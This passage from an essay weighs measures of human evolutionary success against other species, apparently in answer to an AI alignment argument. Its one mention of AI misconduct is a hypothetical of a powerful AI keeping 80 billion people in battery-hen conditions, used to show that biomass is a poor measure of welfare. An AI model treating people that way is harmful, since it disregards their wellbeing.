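where *D* is the number of animals per square kilometre, *W* is adult weight in grams, and the logarithms are to base 10. Equivalently, *D* is about 17,000 ÷ *W*^0.75. Ecologists call this Damuth's law. If one species is ten times as heavy as another, its density is typically 5.6 times lower, and its population weighs 1.8 times as much per square kilometre.

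The table applies the law to roe deer and savanna elephants, using the average weights implied by the census. (Adult weights would lower both densities by about 15% and leave the ratios unchanged.)

| | European roe deer | African savanna elephant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 20 kg | 2,600 kg | elephant 130 times heavier |
| Predicted animals per km² | 10 | 0.26 | 38 deer per elephant |
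| Predicted weight per km² | 200 kg | 680 kg | elephants 3.4 times heavier |
| Actual number | 20 million | 0.5 million | 40 deer per elephant |
| Actual total weight | 0.4 Mt | 1.3 Mt | elephants 3.3 times heavier |

The close match with the actual totals is partly luck, because those totals also depend on how much land each species occupies and how many elephants hunters have killed.

The exponent probably reflects how much food animals need. A mammal's energy needs also rise with the 0.75 power of its weight, so an elephant that weighs as much as 130 deer needs only as much energy as 38 of them. Land that can feed one elephant can therefore feed 38 deer. Damuth concluded that local populations of different species use about the same amount of energy, whatever their body size. Counting therefore favours small bodies and weighing favours large ones, while energy use is roughly neutral (see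 "Geographic range, energy use and persistence as measures"). The bias is much stronger in a count, at 38-fold in this example compared with 3.4-fold for weight.

Measuring biomass at a single moment also favors large animals. Small mammals grow and die faster, and Damuth points out that a small species produces as much new tissue over time as a large one, although less of it is alive on any given day.

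The law describes averages, and individual species lay within about a factor of ten of the line. Damuth examined 15 communities separately, from Arctic tundra to Malaysian rainforest. Their exponents ranged from −0.56 to −0.95, but none differed significantly from −0.75.

Across all life, the number of organisms depends much more on body size than their total weight does. In *The sizes of life*, Tekwa, Catalano and colleagues (2023) sorted all free-living organisms by size, from single-celled microbes to giant sequoias. In their fitted trend, each tenfold increase in body size cuts the number of organisms by a factor of about 8 but raises their total weight by only about a fifth. The trend fits the weights loosely because most biomass is concentrated in two size ranges, one of microbes and one of trees.

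### Humans among mammals of their own size

Counting and weighing rank species of the same body size in the same order, because the more numerous species also has the greater total mass. For a plant-eating mammal of 60 kg, about the weight of an adult human, Damuth's law predicts 4.4 animals per square kilometre. About 8 billion people live on the 133 million square kilometres of land outside Antarctica, which is 60 per square kilometre, or 14 times the prediction.

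Fowler (2009), in *Systemic Management*, fitted a steeper line to a later set of Damuth's data and found that humans were more than 24 times as dense as expected for their size. Only 6 of the 368 species in the data were denser for their size. His figure of 58 people per square kilometre was too high for the 6 billion people then alive, because he took the land outside Antarctica to be a fifth of the Earth's surface instead of about a quarter. Population growth has since made the figure nearly correct.

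People also eat meat, and meat-eaters are usually sparser than plant-eaters. Stephens, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *The limits to population density in birds and mammals*, collected 2,286 density estimates for mammals and fitted an upper limit that about 97.5% of them fall below. For a 60 kg mammal, the limit is about 64 animals per square kilometre for plant-eaters, 16 for species with a mixed diet, and just over 1 for carnivores. Humans, at an average of 60 per square kilometre, are near the limit for plant-eaters and at almost four times the limit for omnivores. The human average includes deserts and mountains, whereas ecologists usually measure animal densities where the animals are present, so this comparison understates human density where people live.

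Stephens and colleagues also estimated a theoretical ceiling on population density. They imagined a single species that eats everything growing above ground in a tropical forest and absorbs 15% of the energy in it. If each animal weighed 60 kg, the species could reach about 470 animals per square kilometre. Bangladesh has more than twice as many people per square kilometre, which is possible because crops are far more digestible than forest vegetation and because people import food.

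Humans used to live at lower densities. In *Extra-metabolic energy use and the rise in human hyper-density*, Burger, Weinberger and Marquet (2017) compared hunter-gatherers who ate mostly plants with 74 species of plant-eating mammal and found that the hunter-gatherers were sparser than expected. Dhaka, the capital of Bangladesh, now has 44,000 people per square kilometre, more than the densest wild rodent in their data, Townsend's vole. The increase took less than 10,000 years, and human bodies changed little in that time, so body size can't explain it.

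High population density explains only part of why humans outnumber other mammals of similar size. Fowler estimates that mammal species of about human size have 2.3 million members on average, which makes humans about 3,400 times as numerous. If humans are 14 to 26 times as dense as expected, a factor of more than 100 remains. Much of it comes from the huge area people live in, and some from the damage people have done to other species. Buffalo (2021), in *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size*, estimated the populations of 172 kinds of animal by multiplying the density expected for their size by the area of their range. He warns that this method underestimates the populations of humans and domesticated animals.

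For the optimist, comparing humans with mammals of similar size gives better evidence of success than the human share of mammal biomass, which is higher partly because humans are large. The most numerous wild land mammal of comparable size in the census is the white-tailed deer, at 45 million, and there are still nearly 180 people for each deer.

### From apes to all life

In the table, the human share falls quickly as the reference class widens. The shares by weight use wet weight for apes and mammals, and carbon mass for the two wider classes.

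| Reference class | Human share by number | Human share by weight |
|---|---|---|
| Great apes | over 99.9% | over 99.7% |
| Mammals | about 8% | 36% |
| Animals | less than 1 in a billion | 2–3% |
| All life | about 1 in 10²⁰ | about 0.01% |

Fewer than a million great apes other than humans survive. According to Our World in Data, all wild primates together weigh about 0.9 million tonnes, or 4% of the weight of wild land mammals, so the other great apes can't weigh more than that.

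Small arthropods dominate a count of individual animals. *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) draws on about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites. It estimates that soil and fallen leaves hold about 10¹⁹ arthropods, to within a factor of two, or more than a billion for each person. About 95% of them are mites and springtails (the latter are tiny wingless relatives of insects).

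Humans and their livestock together weigh about as much as all land arthropods. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate the dry weight of land arthropods, including those above ground, at about 300 Mt. Humans have a dry weight of 130 Mt, and humans and livestock together 340 Mt. The arthropod estimate ranges from 100 to 500 Mt, so humans alone may outweigh all land arthropods or may weigh only about a quarter as much. The estimates for arthropods above ground are the least reliable, because the researchers found only two studies of tropical forests that measured whole tree-dwelling communities. Soil and litter hold about 6 million ants for each person, but all these ants together weigh only a fifth as much as humanity.

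Antarctic krill, shrimp-like animals about as long as a finger, are among the species closest to humans in total weight. Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that krill contain about 50 Mt of carbon, compared with 60 Mt for humans. A krill weighs around a gram, so there are tens of thousands of krill for each person.

According to estimates compiled by Tekwa and colleagues, all life contains about 510 Gt of carbon, including about 450 Gt in plants and 28 Gt in bacteria. Dividing the bacterial total by the carbon in a typical cell gives about 10³⁰ bacteria. About 10²⁸ cells belong to *Pelagibacter*, a group of very small ocean bacteria. The group contains about 6 Mt of carbon if each cell has as much as the smallest marine bacterium that Tekwa and colleagues list, or about 130 Mt if each has as much as a typical marine bacterium. Its total is therefore between a tenth of humanity's and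 twice as much, although its cells outnumber people by about 10¹⁸ to 1.

Part of the fall in the human share comes from comparing one species with groups of many, such as the arthropods, of which biologists have named more than a million species. Among single animal species, humans remain near the top by total weight, just behind cattle and close to krill. Some common forest trees, such as the larches of Siberia, almost certainly weigh more in total than humans. Many species of mite and springtail far outnumber humans.

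Evolutionary theory provides no reason to limit the comparison to mammals. Greenspoon and colleagues chose them partly because wild mammals are icons of conservation and partly because relatively plentiful data were available. Those are good reasons for a census, but they don't help determine which species are successful. In *Humans and other species*, the anthropologist McKee (2003) grants that insects far outnumber people and compares humans with mammals of similar body size.

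The optimist can justify a narrow reference class because the comparison is meant to show how intelligence affected humans. To find out whether a new feature helped or harmed a species, biologists compare it with close relatives that lack the feature. Chimpanzees share most of their genes with humans, reproduce slowly, and probably have many of the same basic wants. Bacteria differ from humans in almost every respect, so their numbers are poor evidence about the effect of intelligence. If intelligence had disconnected human wants from reproduction, humans would probably be doing worse than other apes, but they are doing far better.

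This argument is sound, but it supports a comparison with apes, whereas the headline figure is a share of all mammals. Other apes are also an easy standard to beat, since there are only seven other species of great ape and all are endangered. Doing better than them is evidence only that human-level intelligence has not so far ruined the species that has it.

### Whether weight tracks gene copies

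Weight tracks gene copies reasonably well among mammals because their cells are mostly similar in size. A rough calculation shows that it doesn't when comparing mammals with bacteria.

A man of 70 kg has about 30 trillion cells. About 25 trillion are red blood cells, which lose their nucleus, and the DNA in it, as they mature. Platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot, have no nucleus either. That leaves roughly 3 trillion cells with a full genome, or about 2 trillion in an average person of 50 kg. Each has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, so the total for humanity is

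8 billion people × 2 trillion cells × 2 copies ≈ 3 × 10²² copies

The table compares this with *Pelagibacter*, a useful test because its total weight is probably within a factor of about ten of humanity's. Its genome is much shorter than the human genome, so the comparison depends on whether one counts whole genomes, genes or individual letters of DNA.

| What is compared | Humans | *Pelagibacter* | *Pelagibacter* ÷ humans |
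|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 65 Mt | 6–130 Mt | 0.1–2 |
| Copies of the genome | 3 × 10²² | 10²⁸ | about 300,000 |
| Copies of genes | 6 × 10²⁶ | 10³¹ | about 20,000 |
| Letters of DNA | 10³² | 10³⁴ | about 100 |

*Pelagibacter* leads on all three counts of genetic material, by a factor of at least 100. The gap is larger for bacteria as a whole, which contain about 500 times as much carbon as humans but have about 30 million times as many genome copies.

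Weight is an unreliable guide to the number of gene copies, even within a single body. Fat and muscle cells make up about three-quarters of the weight of a man's cells but well under 1% of their number. Adults gain fat largely by enlarging existing fat cells, so someone who gains 10 kg may add very few gene copies. Much of a tree's trunk is dead wood whose cells no longer contain working genomes.

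A more basic objection is that children do not inherit the copies in most of their parents' cells. Early in development, an embryo sets aside a small group of cells called the germ line, which later gives rise to eggs or sperm. Only these cells pass genes to the next generation. The copies in the skin, liver and brain disappear when the person dies. They contribute to fitness by keeping the body alive and helping it reproduce, so having more of them is an advantage only if it leads to more surviving offspring for the individual or its relatives.

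Suppose two women weigh 50 kg and 100 kg, and each has two children. Each woman passes on the equivalent of one full set of her genes, so if their children do equally well, the women are equally fit, even though the heavier one contributes twice as much to human biomass. In some species, larger animals do have more offspring. Big male elephant seals, for example, win more mates. But their weight makes them fitter only because it helps them have more offspring.

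A tumour is an extreme example of gene copies multiplying without evolutionary success. In 1951 the multiplying cells of a cervical cancer killed Henrietta Lacks, an American woman. Laboratories have grown cells from her tumour ever since and have produced far more copies of her genome than her body ever contained. None of those copies will reach the next human generation, yet her success would be enormous and still increasing if it meant the total number of gene copies.

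Selection produced both elephants and bats that weigh 27 g. Each size worked in the circumstances of its lineage, so the optimist could not use an elephant's greater weight as evidence of greater past success. By Damuth's law, if a species' members became twice as heavy, there would typically be 41% fewer of them, but their total weight would be 19% higher. Measured by biomass, the species would be more successful, even though fewer animals were left to pass on its genes.

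If only the germ line counts, the optimist is back to counting individuals. If each person counts as two copies of the genome that could be passed on, humanity has about 16 billion. A bacterium reproduces by splitting in two, so every cell is a potential ancestor, and *Pelagibacter*'s lead grows from a factor of 300,000 to more than 10¹⁷. Biomass is no better than a head count as a measure of genetic success, so Cannell's original comparison of human and ape numbers is better founded than the biomass argument.

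Head counts have a related flaw in species where most individuals never breed. Nearly all ants are workers that leave few or no offspring, so counting breeding queens or colonies would measure ants' genetic success better than counting every ant. The problem is smaller for humans, because most people who reach adulthood have children.

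## Geographic range, energy use and persistence as measures

Twelve thousand years ago, before farming had spread, people already lived on every continent except Antarctica. There were perhaps 5 million of them, though estimates range from about 1 million to 10 million. At 50 kg each, 5 million people would have weighed 0.25 Mt, less than the roe deer of Europe weigh today. Humans were unremarkable among large mammals in number and total weight, but their geographic range was already close to what it is now. The main habitable lands still without people were the far Arctic and remote islands such as Madagascar and New Zealand.

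### Geographic range

Range is a measure of how adaptable people were before they had modern technology. The range of conditions people lived in began to widen inside Africa. In *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025) assembled 479 dated layers of human occupation from African archaeological sites, between 120,000 and 14,000 years old. They matched each layer to the reconstructed climate and vegetation there at the time, then fitted two statistical models. One assumed that people had always tolerated the same conditions, and the other allowed their tolerance to change. Older sites are scarcer, so the researchers drew 100 samples spread evenly over time. The model with changing tolerance was clearly better in 91 of them.

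People began to use a wider variety of habitats about 70,000 years ago, moving into the forests of West and Central Africa and into deserts. This expansion peaked about 50,000 years ago, when the main ancestors of today's non-Africans left the continent. Some groups had left much earlier, but they contributed no detectable ancestry to people now living outside Africa.

Hallett and colleagues doubt that one invention or a sudden gain in intelligence explains the later success. Andrea Manica, one of the researchers, told The New York Times (2025) that people had not learned in Africa how to live on tundra or steppe, but were doing so by 50,000 years ago. He credits greater contact between populations, which let ideas spread.

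The wide geographic range of humans partly supports the optimist's view. Wants that evolved in Africa kept people alive and reproducing on the Siberian steppe, which was very unlike anything their ancestors had known. But people had spread across nearly all of their present range long before they had sucralose or reliable contraception, so that range doesn't test pessimists' predictions about technology.

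The best reason to take geographic range seriously is that it predicts survival. The palaeontologist David Jablonski reports in *Extinction and the Spatial Dynamics of Biodiversity* that mollusc genera (groups of closely related species) containing many widespread species had a median duration of 130 million years, compared with 32 million for genera with only a few localised species. Payne and Finnegan (2007), in *The effect of geographic range on extinction risk*, found a similar advantage among seabed invertebrates for most of the past 500 million years, even after accounting for each genus's abundance and number of species.

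Range also seems to affect extinction risk more than local abundance does. *Long-term differences in extinction risk among the seven forms of rarity*, an analysis of fossil marine animals, found that a small range was the main risk, followed by dependence on few habitats, while low local abundance had little effect. A fossil study described by the University of Oxford (2024) also found that range was the strongest predictor of extinction among marine invertebrates, and that a narrow temperature tolerance increased the risk. Humans have a large range and live across a wide span of temperatures.

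Part of the correlation between range and persistence may arise because species that last longer have more time to spread. Alzate, Rozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary age correlates with range size across plants and animals*, found that older species tend to have larger ranges, using a sample of more than 26,000 species. The effect is small. A species one standard deviation older than average has a range only about 0.16 standard deviations larger. Fossil studies partly avoid this problem by comparing a group's range in one period with its survival into the next. The latest, *The Extinction Risk–Range Change Relationship* (Straube, Steinbauer and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,215 marine genera over the past 23 million years. It suggests that groups with small ranges are more vulnerable to extinction, and that recent losses of range make little consistent difference once one accounts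 for range size.

Most of this evidence comes from sea animals with shells or skeletons, and Jablonski cautions that applying it to land requires more study. Payne, Al Aswad and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity of mass extinctions*, also conclude that differences in range matter much less to survival during mass extinctions than in ordinary times. Jablonski's data show that at the end of the Cretaceous, when the large dinosaurs died out, 70% of bivalve genera that lived in one or two of the world's 16 marine provinces went extinct. Even among genera that lived in eight or more, 20% went extinct.

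A wide range protects a species against local disasters. Suppose a species lives in four separate regions and has a 10% chance of dying out in each over some period. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all four is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Add a 1% chance of a single disaster that wipes out the species everywhere, and the total risk is just over 1%. Living in more regions would barely reduce it. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and hostile AI could all be worldwide disasters, so the fossil evidence is only limited reassurance about them.

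Range has other defects as a measure. A desert with one person per square kilometre adds as much to the human range as an equal area of Bangladesh. Hallett and colleagues warn that the expansion they found need not mean that the population grew, since deserts were unlikely to support many people. Dogs, house mice and brown rats also share much of the human range because people took them along, deliberately or by accident. Humans also do not have the largest range of any mammal, since orcas live in every ocean and the oceans cover more than twice as much of the Earth as land does.

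### Control of energy

The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed a different standard in *Energy and Evolution* (1976), which equates fitness with control of food energy. Plants capture a limited amount of energy from sunlight each year, and whatever one organism burns is no longer available to others. Organisms also compete for space, water and phosphorus, but Van Valen thought these mattered because they help an organism get or keep energy.

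Van Valen was trying to settle an old disagreement about what natural selection maximises. He listed about ten incompatible answers from earlier biologists, including the number of individuals, efficiency, stability and biomass. He attributed the biomass answer to a 1961 work by Carson, so it had been proposed in biology long before the argument about AI. Van Valen cited it only as one example of how little biologists agreed.

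Van Valen's case against counting individuals resembles the aspen grove problem. If two grass seedlings each grow to fill a field, but the shoots stay joined in one field and separate in the other, a head count gives one plant in the first and thousands in the second. In *Evolution as a Zero Sum Game for Energy*, he adds that biologists usually count offspring for historical reasons. Genetics matured before ecology, and breeding experiments compare individuals of about the same size, so the flaw in counting rarely shows.

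The energy standard also lets the optimist call a whole group fit. Van Valen cited a projection that the genes for blood group A would become rarer worldwide over about 35 years because populations in which they were less common were growing faster. He called this "expansion" and counted it as a form of selection. This kind of population growth, which Cannell emphasises, does change the human gene pool. But Van Valen attributed the different growth rates to culture, so the example does not show that any inherited wants led people to have more children.

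Energy is fairer than number or weight to animals of different sizes. A resting mammal uses about

power in watts = 3.4 × (weight in kg)^0.75

At the densities Damuth's law predicts, roe deer, savanna elephants and plant-eaters of human size would each use about 320 watts per square kilometre. People, at 60 kg each, use about 4,400 watts per square kilometre at rest, or about 14 times as much. The ratio is the same as for density, but here it applies to a typical plant-eating mammal of any size.

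The same adjustment puts humans ahead of cattle. Cattle weigh slightly more in total but need less energy per kilogram. At rest, about 1.5 billion cattle averaging 280 kg need some 350 gigawatts, while 8 billion people averaging 50 kg need 510 gigawatts. Counting energy use beyond rest could reverse the order, because cattle that are growing or producing milk eat far more than their resting needs.

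Van Valen did not think that all of this energy contributes to fitness. A mammal takes in much more than an earthworm, but it is less fit if too little remains for its growth and reproduction. He called the energy available for those purposes "expansive energy" and estimated the human amount from the cost of breastfeeding. He assumed two years of milk for every surviving person, which adds about a third to a mother's food needs, and an average age of 30 among the living:

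(1/3 × 2 years) ÷ 30 years ≈ 2%

So about 2% of the food that people ate went into producing more people. For the 4 billion people of 1976, each eating 2,300 kilocalories a day, that came to about 7 × 10¹³ kilocalories a year. Van Valen calculated a total of the same order of magnitude for one palm species, *Euterpe globosa*, and concluded that the palm and humans were about equally fit.

The number of people has doubled since then, but the comparison is too rough for that to matter. The palm has an advantage because it takes its energy directly from sunlight, while animals live on what plants have already captured. An optimist could reasonably object that a palm is the wrong species to compare humans with. Still, humans are only level with this little-known tree under the most carefully worked-out version of the energy standard.

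That result also depends on leaving out fuel. For people after the Industrial Revolution, Van Valen counted only food, because he thought their other energy use had little to do with what limits their numbers. Food supplies about 110 watts per person, or 900 gigawatts for everyone. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that transport uses about 4,000 gigawatts, a third of humanity's final energy use. Total final energy use is therefore about 12,000 gigawatts, or 1,500 watts per person. Adding food brings this to roughly 1,600 watts, more than a savanna elephant uses at rest.

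Whether energy of this kind should count depends on why energy matters, which biologists still dispute. Vermeij, Grosberg and Roopnarine (2026), in *Reply to Burger et al*, argue that selection favours as much power (energy acquired and spent per unit of time) as an organism's circumstances allow. They also reject the idea that living things share a fixed supply of energy. That supply has probably grown over the long run, partly because of evolution itself, so one species can gain energy without another losing it.

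Humans would clearly do well if success were measured by power. However, Vermeij and colleagues want to study power "without the burden of the concept of fitness", which nobody can apply to fossils and which is unknown for most living species. The optimist's argument is about fitness, so the optimist would need a separate reason to think that burning more fuel amounts to genetic success. A family can burn more fuel, for example by buying a second car, without having more children.

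Desmond and Ramsey mention another measure of ecological dominance, the share of an ecosystem's growth that a species consumes. Land-use researchers in Vienna estimated that the human share of plant growth on land rose from 13% in 1910 to 25% in 2005. Their figure includes crops, grazing by livestock and vegetation that people burn, as well as growth that no longer happens because people have cleared or built on the land. The 25% is a good indication of how much people affect other species, but most of that energy never reaches a human body. The food that people eat contains only about 1% of the energy that land plants capture.

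### Biomass movement

Rosenberg and colleagues combined weight with activity. They define a group's biomass movement as its total weight multiplied by the distance its members travel in a year. Wild land mammals other than bats weigh about 20 Mt and cover an average of 4 km a day, so their movement is

20 Mt × 4 km × 365 ≈ 30 billion tonne-kilometres a year

The human figure is about 4,000 billion, some 40 times the combined total of roughly 100 billion for wild land mammals, birds and land arthropods. Domesticated animals add about 1,000 billion.

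Engines account for most of the human lead. Cars and motorcycles provide about 65% of human movement and aircraft another 10%. Walking contributes 600 billion tonne-kilometres a year, six times the central estimate for the wild animals but below the researchers' upper bound of 700 billion. Marine animals still move more than people do, at about 30,000 billion tonne-kilometres a year, even though fishing and whaling have reduced their movement by some 60% since 1850.

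Human movement has grown about 40-fold over the same period. Human biomass has grown about eightfold, so each kilogram of it now travels roughly five times as far. The increase in distance reflects roads, railways and cheap fuel. Movement is a flawed measure of evolutionary success, because someone who takes a job farther from home raises the human total without leaving more descendants.

Large animals make up a larger share of biomass movement than of total weight. Mammals over 50 kg account for about half the weight of wild land mammals other than bats, but about 80% of their movement. Around 2 million Arctic terns migrate from pole to pole every year, farther than any other animal, yet because they weigh only 100 g each, their combined biomass movement is half that of the world's grey wolves. Rosenberg and colleagues offer biomass movement as a way to compare human and animal activity,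 and do not claim that it measures fitness.

### Persistence

Humans look much less exceptional by how long they have lasted. *Lithic Miniaturization Provides a Signature of an MIS4‐3 Southern Dispersal*, a review of early stone tools, gives *Homo sapiens* a history of about 300,000 years. A typical mammal species lasts about a million. As a simple model, suppose that every mammal species faces the same constant risk of extinction and lasts a million years on average. The share that survive for at least 300,000 years is then

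e^(−0.3) ≈ 74%

Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, and in this model about three-quarters of mammal species would last at least that long. *Homo erectus* lasted about two million years, which only 14% of species would do in the same model. Modern humans would need to survive another 1.7 million years to match it.

Nobody can give humans a final score for persistence, because they are not extinct. But their survival so far limits how large long-standing natural risks can have been. With a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction every year, humans would have had only a 5% chance of lasting 300,000 years. The selection effect that Cannell acknowledges calls for some caution here too. The record is much less informative about dangers that people created recently. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. If they had carried a 0.5% chance of human extinction every year, which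 would be a terrible risk, humans would still have had a 67% chance of reaching the present.

It is also unclear what has to persist. Palaeontologists usually identify fossil species by their shape, so a lineage that changes enough gets a new name, and the old species is recorded as ending even though its lineage survives. Van Valen points out that everyone alive has ancestors from the Precambrian, more than 540 million years ago. All living things therefore rank equally if persistence means an unbroken line of descent, whereas a lineage that adapts to new conditions can count as a failure if persistence means keeping the same form.

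Vermeij and colleagues call it "dubious" to equate fitness with persistence. They argue that organisms with little power can survive for a very long time because even the most powerful species cannot effectively eliminate them. A species may therefore last by avoiding more powerful ones. Persistence is still the measure most closely related to pessimists' fear that humans will die out.

### The yardsticks compared

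In 2003 Charles Fowler and Larry Hobbs compared humans with other species on several measures. They found humans orders of magnitude away from the norm in population, energy use, consumption of biomass and range. They therefore doubted that the human way of life is sustainable, although an optimist could cite the same numbers as evidence of success. The table shows where humans stand on each measure.

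| Yardstick | Where humans stand | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Number of individuals | About 8% of mammals, and far behind many mites and springtails | Favours small bodies |
| Biomass | 36% of mammals, and just behind cattle among animal species | Favours large bodies and includes cells that pass on no genes |
| Geographic range | Near the top among land mammals, though orcas cover more area | Ignores how many live there, and rats and dogs share it |
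| Food energy | About 14 times a typical plant-eating mammal per square kilometre | Most of it does not go into offspring |
| Energy for growth and reproduction | Roughly level with one species of palm in 1976 | Very rough, and hard to estimate for most species |
| All energy, including fuel | Probably first | Has no agreed connection with fitness |
| Share of plant growth on land | About 25%, probably first | Includes livestock feed and growth that people prevented |
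| Biomass movement | 40 times wild land animals, but about an eighth of marine animals | Depends mostly on vehicles |
| Persistence | About 300,000 years, which most mammal species reach | The final result is unknown |

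## Whether livestock count towards human success

Domesticated mammals weigh about 650 Mt, more than humans and wild mammals combined. How a writer counts them therefore affects the human share more than any plausible error in the census. A writer can credit livestock to humans, who control them, credit them to their own lineages, or leave them out. The table applies each treatment to the totals for 1850 and today.

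| Treatment of domesticated mammals | Human share in 1850 | Human share today | Heaviest today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count for humans | 47% | 95% | Humans and their animals, 17 times all wild mammals |
| Count for their own lineages | 13% | 36% | Cattle, narrowly |
| Left out | 20% | 86% | Humans, 6 times all wild mammals |

Counting livestock raises the human share of mammal biomass but makes human growth since 1850 look slower, at about sixfold instead of eightfold.

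### Livestock as a human resource

Our World in Data describes humans as dominant through both their own numbers and the animals they raise. This is reasonable as a description of ecological impact. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* (Cravino, Perelló and Brazeiro, 2024) reports that livestock production occupies over a quarter of the world's land.

The claim that livestock count towards human evolutionary success needs evidence that they help people reproduce. The best evidence comes from adults' ability to digest milk sugar. Most mammals lose this ability after weaning, but gene variants that preserve it into adulthood became common in several herding populations within the last 10,000 years. This is among the strongest signs of recent selection that geneticists have found in humans. Carriers left more descendants than other people did, and the variants would have been useless to them without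 animals to milk.

A measure of human success should include the benefit people get from livestock, but not the animals' weight, because the benefit already appears in the number of people. Counting both a cow and the child who grew up on her milk counts the same success twice. Similarly, ecologists who weigh the world's ants don't include the aphids that some ants herd for the sugary liquid they excrete.

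Weight is also a poor guide to how much people get from their animals. Cattle, buffalo, sheep and goats make up about 51% of mammal biomass and pigs about 3%, yet Cravino and colleagues attribute 40% of the world's animal protein to pigs and only 25% to ruminants such as cattle and sheep. Per tonne of living animal, pigs therefore supply about 27 times as much protein. These protein figures appear to cover meat and not milk, so they understate what cattle provide. Pigs grow quickly and farmers slaughter them young, so a small herd yields a lot of meat over a year. If farmers replaced beef cattle with pigs, people could eat as much meat as before while the combined biomass of humans and livestock fell.

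Livestock also eat food that could support people. According to *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships*, a third of the world's arable land grows animal feed. If animals turn a tenth of the energy in their feed into meat and milk, a field that could feed ten people with crops feeds only one through livestock. According to the same review, land probably doesn't limit human population growth, so smaller herds might not lead to more people. But in that case, much of the weight of livestock exists because people enjoy meat and milk and can afford them, which makes it closer to the yachts in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument than to offspring.

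### Livestock as lineages of their own

The science writer Stephen Budiansky argued in *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992) that domestication was a good evolutionary bargain for the animals. Those that tolerated people gained food and protection from predators, and eventually far outnumbered their relatives that kept away. The best evidence for this is that there are several hundred million dogs and perhaps 250,000 wolves.

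The archaeologist Melinda Zeder defines domestication as a lasting, mutualistic relationship in which one organism takes considerable control over another's reproduction and care to secure a more predictable supply of something it uses. In her definition, the other organism also gains an advantage over those of its kind that remain outside the relationship. The domesticator need not be human, and *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* applies a similar definition to damselfish that protect swarms of tiny crustaceans, whose waste fertilises the fish's algae farms.

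*Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, a review of definitions of domestication, traces the question of who domesticated whom to the anthropologist David Rindos. He thought one could equally well say that plants chose humans to protect and spread them. According to the review, there is little need to include benefit in the definition, because from an adaptationist perspective an organism won't evolve traits that give it no advantage.

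That makes mutualism easy to establish but weakens what it implies. Scientific American's *From Two Bulls, Nine Million Dairy Cows* reports that breeders have made Holstein dairy cows tall and thin, partly for milk and partly because show judges like the look, although shorter, rounder cows are more likely to become pregnant. Genes for a bony frame have an "advantage" in this setting only because people prefer them.

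The historian Yuval Noah Harari accepts that farm animals are an evolutionary success but denies that this has been good for them. In *Sapiens*, he suggests that a wild rhinoceros from a species close to extinction is probably more content than a calf that spends its short life in a tiny box. He explains that calves evolved to need their mothers and play because wild calves that lacked these needs tended to die. A farmer can now keep a calf alive without its mother or play, but the calf still feels the need for both.

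Harari's point is a serious problem for anyone who treats biomass as a sign of welfare. If a powerful AI kept 80 billion people in conditions like those of battery hens, human biomass would be ten times its current level.

### Leaving livestock out

One argument for excluding livestock is that natural selection no longer governs them. Ibbotson and Closs (2023) write in *End of Darwinism* that the Darwinian process "breaks down" for domesticated animals in particular. This is too strong, because farm animals still differ in heritable ways that affect how many offspring they leave, and Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with domestic breeds. However, people's preferences now determine most of those differences in reproduction.

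There is a better case for leaving livestock out of the comparison, because they resemble a company's stock of goods. Adding their biomass to the human total counts their benefit twice, since that total already reflects it. Counting livestock as the success of cattle credits cattle with decisions that farmers made. Without livestock, humans make up 86% of the combined biomass of humans and wild mammals.

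However, that figure removes the livestock and leaves their land empty. Without farm animals, wild herbivores would occupy much of the pasture. Suppose they added 350 Mt, half of what Manzano and colleagues estimate for large wild mammals in prehistoric times. The human share would be

390 ÷ (390 + 61 + 350) ≈ 49%

So the 86% partly reflects the space that livestock have taken from wild mammals. Counting livestock towards the success of their own lineages avoids both this problem and the double counting, and it ranks cattle first. It is the most defensible choice if biomass is to measure the success of a species.

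### Cattle and the aurochs

The 2023 census puts cattle at 420 Mt, 8% more than humans, but this lead is uncertain. Daily Maverick (2025) gives the same laboratory's newer estimate of human biomass as 420 Mt, which would make the two equal. In IEEE Spectrum's *Planet of the Cows*, Smil estimated that cattle outweighed people by at least 60% in 2015, at about 590 Mt. Most of the disagreement is about the average animal's weight. With 1.5 billion animals, the two cattle totals imply averages of 280 kg and nearly 400 kg.

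In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell calls humans "probably the most successful mammal species ever". He also warns readers to be careful about any definition of peak fitness that favours a species other than the one on top. If mammal species are ranked by total body mass, the top one is probably the cow rather than humans.

Cattle descend from the aurochs, a large wild ox that once lived across much of Europe, Asia and North Africa. People in the Near East began to domesticate it roughly 10,500 years ago, and genetic evidence suggests they started with only about 80 females. A separate domestication in South Asia produced humped cattle. Wild aurochs declined as people hunted them and turned their habitat into farmland, and the last known one, a cow, died in a Polish forest in 1627.

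Domestic cattle and wild aurochs began with nearly the same instincts. Cattle became the heaviest mammal population on Earth because people managed them, while wild aurochs died out because people hunted them. A biologist who studied only what an aurochs wanted could not have predicted which branch would flourish.

### Two bulls

Modern dairy breeding shows even more clearly that humans control which animals reproduce. Dairy farmers began using artificial insemination in the 1940s, and frozen semen later let a bull father calves for decades, even after his death. *A limited number of Y chromosome lineages is present in North American Holsteins* (2015) traced the male-line ancestry of 62,897 North American bulls born between 1950 and 2013. All bulls then in use for artificial insemination descended in the male line from two animals born in 1880. By the 2010s, nearly all of those lines ran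 through two bulls of the 1960s, Round Oak Rag Apple Elevation (51%) and Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief (49%).

About 1,800 bulls were represented in the breed in the early 1950s, according to Scientific American. Bovine Veterinarian's *Dairy Genetic Diversity Concerns Highlighted* reports that one bull, Chief, had 16,000 daughters and more than 2 million great-granddaughters.

Hoard's Dairyman's *Three “young” bulls* points out that many bulls besides these two still contribute to the Holstein breed through their female descendants. A Y chromosome passes almost unchanged from father to son, while the rest of an ancestor's contribution halves on average with each generation. Male lines also die out by chance in any population.

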